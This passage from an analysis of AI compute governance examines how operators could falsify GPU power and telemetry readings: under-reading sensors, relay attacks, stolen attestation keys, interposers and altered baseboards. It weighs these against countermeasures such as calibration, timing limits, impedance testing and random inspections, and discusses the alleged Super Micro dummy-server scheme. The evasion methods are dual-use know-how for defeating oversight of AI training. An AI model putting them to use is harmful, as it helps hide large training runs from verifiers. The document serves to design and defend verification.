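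On Hopper, the best independent check comes from Kocher and colleagues, who trained 500 small models on an H100 and compared its energy readings with those of a calibrated external meter. The two energy totals had a correlation of 0.99 over complete training runs, but only 0.64 over single passes through the training data. The cause was the nvidia-smi program, which collected ten or fewer samples during 39% of the passes. When the researchers called NVIDIA's library directly in a later experiment, the correlation for single passes rose to 0.99.

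The fault was in the software that collected the readings, not in the sensor. Each sample's signature would have been valid, so a verifier also needs to know how many samples to expect. Correlation with the meter is also limited evidence of accuracy, because a sensor that always reads 5% low would still correlate perfectly.

Blackwell's power readings have had less scrutiny. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) uses readings from B200 and B300 boards to distinguish a busy GPU from one that sits idle between programs, which doesn't require great accuracy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a server with two Blackwell cards and compared two sources for the CPUs' power, but had only one for the GPUs. It subtracted the power used by the GPUs, CPUs and memory from the server's total and attributed the remainder to fans, conversion losses and other parts. If each GPU drew 600 watts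 and its sensor read 5% low, the missing 60 watts would be counted in that remainder.

No published study appears to compare a B200's built-in sensor with a calibrated external meter. In April 2026, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* still cited 5% as the error for NVIDIA GPUs in general, and a verifier would probably have to start from that figure.

### The room that error leaves for a lie

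A verifier that accepts honest errors of 5% has to accept a GPU that reads 5% low. In the earlier eight-GPU example, under-reporting by 3% gained the operator 17 minutes a day at full power, and under-reporting by 5% would gain about 28. The operator might not need to tamper with anything, because it could test its GPUs and put the ones that naturally read low in the monitored servers.

A small error matters more in a large data center. If 10,000 H100s at full power all read 5% low, 350 kilowatts would go unreported, enough to run another 500 H100s. But Yang and colleagues found that honest errors vary from card to card, so it would be suspicious if thousands of cards were all wrong by the same amount in the same direction. A meter on the building's power supply could show the total bias, even if it couldn't identify the cards responsible.

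The verifier could also reduce the margin by calibrating each GPU. Yang and colleagues found that a card's reported power follows an almost perfectly straight line:

reported power = *a* × true power + *b*

The values of *a* and *b* differ between cards, but correcting for them removed nearly all the remaining error. A verifier could measure both with its own meter when it registers the GPU. If *a* was 0.97 at registration and is 0.35 a year later, someone has almost certainly altered the circuit.

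To repeat the measurement, an inspector would have to run a fixed program on fixed data with a meter attached. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compared ways of filling the arrays in its H100 and H200 tests, such as with constant or random numbers, and found that the choice changed power draw by up to 100 watts. An operator could respond with an alteration that it switched off during inspections, but that would be harder to build and would leave more for the inspector to find.

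### A genuine answer from the wrong GPU

A reading can also be accurate and properly signed but come from the wrong GPU. Parno described this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*. The manufacturer's certificate proves that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer contains that TPM. Malicious software can therefore forward a user's challenge to a TPM in another machine and return that TPM's answer. Parno called this a cuckoo attack, and the more general name is a relay attack.

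In a GPU server, the operator would relay the BMC's requests to an idle GPU elsewhere while the GPU in the monitored slot worked at full power. The BMC would set up a secured session with the idle GPU and receive its true power reading of, say, 70 watts. This would work even though the relay equipment couldn't read or change the messages.

Recording each GPU's public key at registration and accepting only that key from its slot would prevent another GPU from answering in a registered GPU's place, because no other GPU has its key. Relay would still be possible in a different form, which *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) points out for public kiosk computers. An attacker can remove the genuine kiosk, put an impostor in its place, and forward challenges to the genuine one. The user knows the genuine kiosk's key and receives a valid signature from it, but types a password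 into the impostor.

In a relay attack on GPUs, a registered GPU sits idle in another room and answers the verifier's challenges while an unregistered GPU does the work in its slot. The operator would need one idle registered GPU for every GPU it hid this way. An operator that already had unregistered GPUs could also run them in a building the verifier didn't know about, so relay would mainly let it use the monitored site's power, cooling and fast network. Once the GPUs' keys are recorded, dealing with relay is therefore mostly a matter of finding undeclared chips.

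### Limits on response time

Relaying a message takes time, so a verifier could reject answers that arrive too late. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) traces the idea, called distance bounding, to a 1994 protocol by Brands and Chaum. Systems such as contactless payment cards and wireless car keys are exposed to the same attack. Because no signal travels faster than light, the greatest possible distance to the device that answered is

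distance = speed of light × (response time − processing time) ÷ 2

The difficulty is that the verifier would have to know the processing time to within a few nanoseconds, because light travels 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. Parno reported that TPMs took half a second or more to sign something, that the time varied considerably, and that light could circle the Earth about four times in that period. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) found that newer security chips are faster but still vary too much. *simTPM* (2019), a design for a security chip on a phone's SIM card, considered a limit of 721 microseconds, in which light could travel 108 kilometers and back.

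Fink and colleagues tried a looser limit, based on the total time for 200 exchanges. They measured the normal variation on a desktop computer and two kinds of security hardware, and calculated that an attacker would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits a second to stay within the limit. They considered this good protection for a kiosk, because the link would need a cable that anyone could notice. But a GPU data center is full of cables, and 400-gigabit network links are common there.

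A trusted device next to the GPU could measure its response time more precisely than a distant verifier could. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) uses such a proximity check to protect Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive software inside a processor. A governance controller in the BMC is in the right place to do the same for a GPU. But a signal takes only about 0.2 microseconds to travel through 20 meters of fiber and back, and the GPU's response time over a slow sideband bus would vary by much more than that. One server may also hold eight identical GPUs, and distance doesn't identify which one replied. Response-time limits could probably confirm what region a GPU is in, but they are a poor way to confirm which slot it occupies.

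### Tying the reading to the work

A GPU could instead prove that the chip reporting its power is also the one doing the computing, perhaps by using one secret for both its sideband session and the session that protects its main PCIe link.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) does something similar for protected software on a processor. One program encrypts the verifier's random number with a key that only programs on that machine can derive, and a second program has to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the second program derives a different key and cannot decrypt the number.

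This assumes that computing must go through the protected link. A customer who rents a GPU can insist on that, but an operator that owns the server can run its own driver and leave an unregistered GPU's link unprotected, unless the GPU won't work over an unprotected link. *TEE Anchor* (2026) has a similar limitation. It lets an organization vouch for its own machines but doesn't consider attackers with physical access to them, and in governance the organization under suspicion has that access.

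The verifier could also send every registered GPU a demanding task at the same moment, such as the timed puzzles and memory tests of Monfared and colleagues, so that no GPU is free to do another's task. A one-minute test each day would take 0.07% of the GPUs' time, plus the time to pause and resume their work. The test works only if the operator has no undeclared GPUs of the same model and can't borrow any from a company outside the agreement.

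A verifier might also recognize a particular GPU by its behavior. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences in a GPU's memory system as a fingerprint and combines this with evidence of network location. The tests by Monfared and colleagues couldn't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, so this would be an improvement. The method works only if the fingerprint stays stable as the GPU ages and an operator can't imitate it. A relay could also forward the whole test to the registered GPU, which would pass.

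The verifier can detect a relayed reading by measuring something fixed to the slot, such as its power draw. A relayed reading of 70 watts will not match an outside probe that shows the GPU in that slot drawing 700. The operator could make the distant GPU draw the same power, but the readings would then reveal the consumption the operator wanted to hide. To test the match, the verifier could request bursts of heavy work at random times. Each burst should last several seconds, because the H100's standard power reading is a one-second average. This seems the most reliable defense against relaying, but it requires an outside probe, which authentication was supposed to make unnecessary.

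### Stolen keys

Every purely cryptographic defense assumes that the GPU's secret key stays inside the GPU. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract attestation keys and use them to undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing (SecurityWeek). They attacked the security features of Intel and AMD processors, so their work isn't evidence that anyone can extract the key fused into a GPU. But Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its protections, and a dishonest operator always has physical access.

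A stolen GPU key would remove both safeguards. Ordinary software could sign any power reading in the registered GPU's name, without an altered circuit or an idle GPU in another room. Parno made the equivalent point about TPMs, that cutting off the network doesn't prevent a cuckoo attack if the malicious software already has a genuine key. The verifier could revoke the key, but only after learning about the theft, and outside measurements are one of the few ways it might find out.

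### What authentication still achieves

Supporters of authentication can accept nearly all of this and still argue that authentication removes the easiest attacks. On an unauthenticated link, an operator that takes control of a baseboard controller can falsify every reading from eight GPUs, and may be able to copy the method to other servers as software. With signed readings from genuine firmware, the operator has to open each module to alter its power circuit, supply an idle GPU for each one it hides, or extract a key from each chip, and it can't distribute any of these methods as software.

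Rahman and Tajdari go further, arguing that once the readings are trustworthy, an operator can hide training only by diluting it with other work or idle time, which they consider uneconomic for the largest models. However, the safeguards they suggest for the readings begin in the GPU's firmware, after the sensing circuit.

This may not matter much for their current classifier, since its second stage relies on the pattern of the readings over time. But they expect energy to become more important as evaders learn to disguise other signals, and an altered circuit falsifies energy totals.

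Supporters of outside meters have the better argument about power, because signatures and other cryptography can't show whether someone has altered the circuit that measures it. For the other three readings, authentication gives a verifier most of the assurance it needs, provided that the firmware is sound and the keys are safe. It also makes power easier to check, because an operator that has altered the circuit can no longer adjust the temperature and activity readings to match. A verifier with signed readings might therefore need to meter each GPU only at registration and during occasional inspections, rather than continuously.

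## How many servers would have to be altered, and who would notice

Falsifying one server's readings can't hide a large training run. Physical spoofing would matter to AI governance only if someone did it to hundreds of servers without getting caught. Skeptics of the threat argue that this would cost too much and involve too many people. Others reply that an owner with enough money could build the spoofing into every board it buys.

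The number of servers depends on what the operator wants to hide. Consider a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, spread over 90 days. At the rate used earlier for an H100, an eight-GPU server does about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so the run needs

10²⁵ ÷ (2.8 × 10²⁰ × 90) ≈ 400 servers

Four hundred servers are 40% of a fleet of 1,000 but only 5% of a fleet of 8,000. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Hiding a run of that size would take about 4,000 servers, half of the larger fleet.

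### From one server to hundreds

A software change is the easiest to repeat across servers. An operator that can run its own program on one BMC can probably copy it to 400 others in an afternoon, and remove it just as quickly before an inspection. Examining the circuit boards wouldn't reveal the program, so the verifier would have to rely on attestation of the BMC's firmware.

Technicians have to fit interposers one at a time. If each took two hours (a figure assumed for illustration), 400 servers would take 800 hours, or a week's work for 20 people. Their wages would be trivial next to the price of the servers, but 20 more people would know about the cheating. Repairs would also risk exposing it, because any technician who opened a server might find the interposer. At the fault rate estimated earlier from Meta's cluster, 400 servers would have up to about 480 hardware faults a year.

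An operator could avoid most of this work by ordering boards with the change built in. Suppose the design costs $10 million, also an invented figure. Over 400 servers, that comes to $25,000 each, about a tenth of the price of eight $30,000 GPUs. Over 8,000 servers, it falls to $1,250 each, or about 0.5%. Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers might tolerate 1% to 2% in extra costs for tamper protection in typical cases, so a large operator might spend less on cheating than an honest one spends on compliance.

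Technicians could install the boards without knowing they had been altered. However, the operator would need a willing manufacturer, whose engineers might notice the change or talk about it. NVIDIA normally supplies the baseboard in its eight-GPU servers, so the operator would also have to replace a part that arrives with expensive GPUs on it.

### What each adversary could reach

| Adversary | Where it could interfere | Main obstacle |
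|---|---|---|
| Cloud tenant | Usually nowhere, though a tenant that rents a whole server might reach a badly configured BMC | It never touches the hardware |
| Company that owns its servers | The sensing circuit, the link, the GPU's bus address, the BMC and the report; the baseboard if a manufacturer helps | Employees who might talk, and signed GPU firmware |
| Smuggler | The GPU's bus address and the report, at the site where the GPUs are supposed to be | It no longer has the GPUs, so it can't easily answer signed challenges |
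| State with its own board makers | All seven positions, including GPU firmware if it controls the chipmaker | Evidence that inspectors might find later |

A cloud tenant is unlikely to physically spoof GPU readings across a whole fleet, because the cloud company usually has no reason to help a customer deceive it.

On an unauthenticated link, a smuggler could use substitute devices to make GPUs appear present after they were gone. If the verifier sent fresh challenges, the smuggler would have to relay them to the buyer, who would have to keep the smuggled GPUs connected.

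If governance controllers are added after manufacture, smugglers or owners could divert some servers before the controllers are fitted, and would then have no readings to falsify. A verifier could inspect every server on its list without finding the diverted ones. Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofits may need additional supply-chain security.

### The chance of finding an altered server

Inspectors don't need to examine every server. If a share *f* of the servers is altered, and an inspector recognizes an altered one with probability *q*, each randomly chosen server has a probability *fq* of exposing the operator. The probability that one inspection finds nothing is 1 − *fq*. For *n* inspections, the chance of at least one detection is therefore about

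1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

If 5% of servers are altered and inspectors examine 60, recognizing every altered server they examine, the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. If they recognize only 30% of the altered servers they examine, the chance falls to 60%.

| Share altered | Chance of detection in 60 inspections, *q* = 1 | Chance of detection in 60 inspections, *q* = 0.3 | Inspections for a 95% chance, *q* = 1 | Inspections for a 95% chance, *q* = 0.3 |
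|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 17% | 299 | 998 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 | 199 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 | 19 |

Fleet size hardly affects these results if the fleet is much larger than the sample and the altered share stays the same. Sixty inspections work about as well for 80,000 servers as for 8,000. But an operator that hid the same 400-server run among 80,000 servers would have altered only 0.5% of them, so sixty inspections would be less likely to find an altered server.

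Repeated visits help too. If inspectors chose 60 servers afresh each year and the operator left its alterations in place, the 60% chance would rise to 93% over three years.

The formula assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to detect an alteration, which may be wrong for identical boards. Suppose *q* = 0.3 because there is a 30% chance that the inspectors' test can detect this design. If it can't, it will miss every altered board, so the overall chance of detection can't exceed 30% even if they inspect all 8,000 servers. A verifier worried about boards ordered in bulk should therefore use several kinds of test, because inspecting more servers with the same one may achieve little.

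### Recognizing an altered board

Seals raise *q* by leaving marks when someone opens a server, but they can't reveal a change made before the verifier applied them. To detect an earlier change, inspectors need to compare the board with a genuine one, either by checking it against a photograph or X-ray or by testing whether the two behave alike electrically.

Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *PDNPulse*, developed an electrical test based on a board's power delivery network, the wiring and components that supply its chips with power. Almost any added chip needs power, so connecting one usually changes the network's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. The test has four steps:

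1. The inspector disconnects the board's power and places probes at several points on the network.
2. An instrument sends signals at frequencies from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz and records the impedance at 1,024 of them.
3. The inspector repeats this on several genuine boards to learn how much they normally differ.
4. If the board under test differs from the genuine ones by more than that normal variation allows, it fails.

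The wide range of frequencies is useful because a circuit board resonates at some of them. *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains that even small changes affect impedance more at those frequencies.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on seven kinds of board. These are the results for six:

| Board | Boards tested | Difference to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom microprocessor board | 4 | An added chip or resistor, switched on and off | All detected, no false alarms |
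| Arduino Due, a hobbyist computer | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Added malicious circuits | All detected, no false alarms, with three or five probe points |
| PYNQ-Z2, a development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | A recycled main chip | Some errors with a single pass mark |
| PC motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | One different transistor | All detected, no false alarms |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper components | All detected, no false alarms |
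| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Copies of the same design | All detected, no false alarms |

The motherboard result is impressive because the test detected a change to one component on a board with hundreds, but the samples are tiny. The test raised no false alarms on five genuine boards, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45%. Even at a rate of 2%, an honest operator would have a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 inspections.

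The number of probe points also matters. With one point on the Arduino Due, accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, depending on the point. In a simulation where the board's own components masked an added chip, measurements from single points elsewhere were right at most 52.3% of the time, little better than chance. Measurements between two points on either side of the chip worked better, though accuracy fell as the points got further apart.

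The errors on the PYNQ-Z2 came from differences between production batches. Two of the three genuine boards had main chips made in the same week, and the third had one made 12 weeks earlier. The third board differed more from the other two than one of those two did from a board with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues suggest recording reference boards from several batches. A data center that had bought servers over several years could need many reference boards.

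No published test appears to cover a GPU baseboard, and an altered sensing circuit might be particularly hard to detect. Zhu and colleagues estimated that they could detect an added resistor larger than 0.02 ohms on their custom board. The sensing resistor in the earlier 27-watt example was 0.001 ohms, so reducing it to 35% of its value would change the resistance by about a thirtieth of that amount. A GPU board's power network should have a lower impedance, which would make smaller changes detectable, but nobody seems to have measured whether a change this small would be. Calibrating the GPU against an outside meter, as described earlier, would be a more direct check.

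### When there is no genuine board to compare

A verifier may not be able to get a trustworthy reference board, especially if the suspected state also makes the boards. In *Parasitic Circus*, Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried using the board's design files instead, simulating how a genuine board should respond and comparing the result with measurements of a physical board.

In one experiment, capacitors were added to a board with 242 components to imitate tampering, producing six configurations. Each measurement was scored by its distance from each simulation, so a lower score means a closer match. With five capacitors, the score was 21.3 against the correct simulation and at least 715 against the others. With three, it was 30 against the correct simulation and 41.8 against the two-capacitor one, a much smaller gap.

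In one case, the method matched a board with seven capacitors more closely to the simulation with five (a score of 60.2) than to its own (170). Saadat Safa and colleagues tested only one design and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. Their method also requires the verifier to know the approximate electrical characteristics of the components, and a state that supplied false design files could make an altered board match them.

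Saadat Safa and colleagues write that most existing methods, including X-rays and visual inspection, scale poorly, cost a lot or detect only some kinds of tampering. But *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which is about tests on chips, notes that external electrical tests are usually worse than imaging at locating an inserted circuit. Inspectors could use an electrical test to pick out suspicious boards and then X-ray only those.

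### Advance notice and substituted servers

All of the detection probabilities depend on a random sample. If the operator chooses which servers the inspectors examine, it can show them only genuine ones.

Advance notice of inspections has a similar but weaker effect. If an operator with 400 altered servers could restore 320 of them before the inspectors arrived, the altered share of an 8,000-server fleet would fall from 5% to 1%. The chance of detection in 60 inspections would drop from 95% to 45% if inspectors recognized every altered server they examined, and from 60% to 17% if *q* is 0.3. At two hours a server, 16 technicians could do the restoration in a week. Replacing altered baseboards would take longer than removing interposers, which is one disadvantage of building the change into the boards.

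The operator could also substitute a server after the inspectors choose one. To prevent this, inspectors could choose at the rack, watch the server from then on, and have its GPUs sign a fresh challenge to confirm their identity. Checking a printed serial number isn't enough, because the sticker can be moved to another server.

Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now but labor-intensive. The same survey describes an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues, who don't consider its highest level feasible yet. That level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware samples.

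### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The best-documented deception of this kind led to charges in March 2026, when US prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to send servers containing restricted NVIDIA GPUs to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

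Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived two sets of inspectors. When Super Micro's compliance team arranged an audit for August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers they had already sent to China. In December 2025, they allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

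The indictment gives some idea of the labor involved. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, reports that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, expected to need about 100 people, plus forklift operators and a shuttle bus. Gerut puts the number of dummies in the hundreds, while the Justice Department puts it in the thousands, which fits better with the audit's reported total of 2,107 units in three warehouses.

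This audit covered 35 times as many units as the 60 inspections in the earlier example, and it apparently found nothing. Counting boxes and labels has a *q* near zero for a good replica, so counting more doesn't help. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers and having their GPUs sign a challenge would probably have exposed the scheme.

The inspectors allegedly weren't entirely independent either. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, helped manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space. Gerut adds that during the August audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly off site at entertainment paid for by the buyer.

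Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the third defendant remains at large. Prosecutors haven't charged the company.

Other cases involve disguise or diversion on a smaller scale. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Houston case in which prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced NVIDIA's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist. In Taiwan, prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs went to China. If 57% of the servers were gone, a proper check of four chosen at random would have had about a 97% chance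 of finding at least one missing.

None of these reports describes an altered board or false sideband readings. The people involved didn't need either, because the inspectors relied on paperwork, labels and appearances.

### Whether cost and exposure would deter an operator

In the Super Micro case, people were apparently willing to organize a large physical deception when billions of dollars of sales depended on it, so the labor of altering many servers is unlikely on its own to deter a determined operator. But the scheme left messages, camera footage and many potential witnesses, and prosecutors brought charges within seven months of the August audit. A company that fitted interposers to hundreds of servers would run similar risks, and would have to keep the devices hidden for as long as it wanted false readings.

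Building the change into boards would reduce the number of witnesses, but the operator would have to choose how many boards to alter. If it altered only 400 of its 8,000 servers, it would pay the full design cost for a small batch, and inspectors might notice that the fleet contained two kinds of board. If it altered all 8,000, the cost per server would be tiny and no board would differ from the rest. But every inspected server would then be altered, so with a *q* of 0.3, ten inspections would have a 97% chance of exposing the operator.

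An operator that altered its whole fleet would therefore need a design that the inspectors' tests couldn't detect. A company would find this difficult if the verifier could get genuine boards directly from an honest manufacturer. A state with its own board makers would have a much better chance, because it could supply altered boards as references and give the verifier matching design files. A verifier facing such a state would do better to rely on its own power meters, which don't require it to know what a genuine board looks like.
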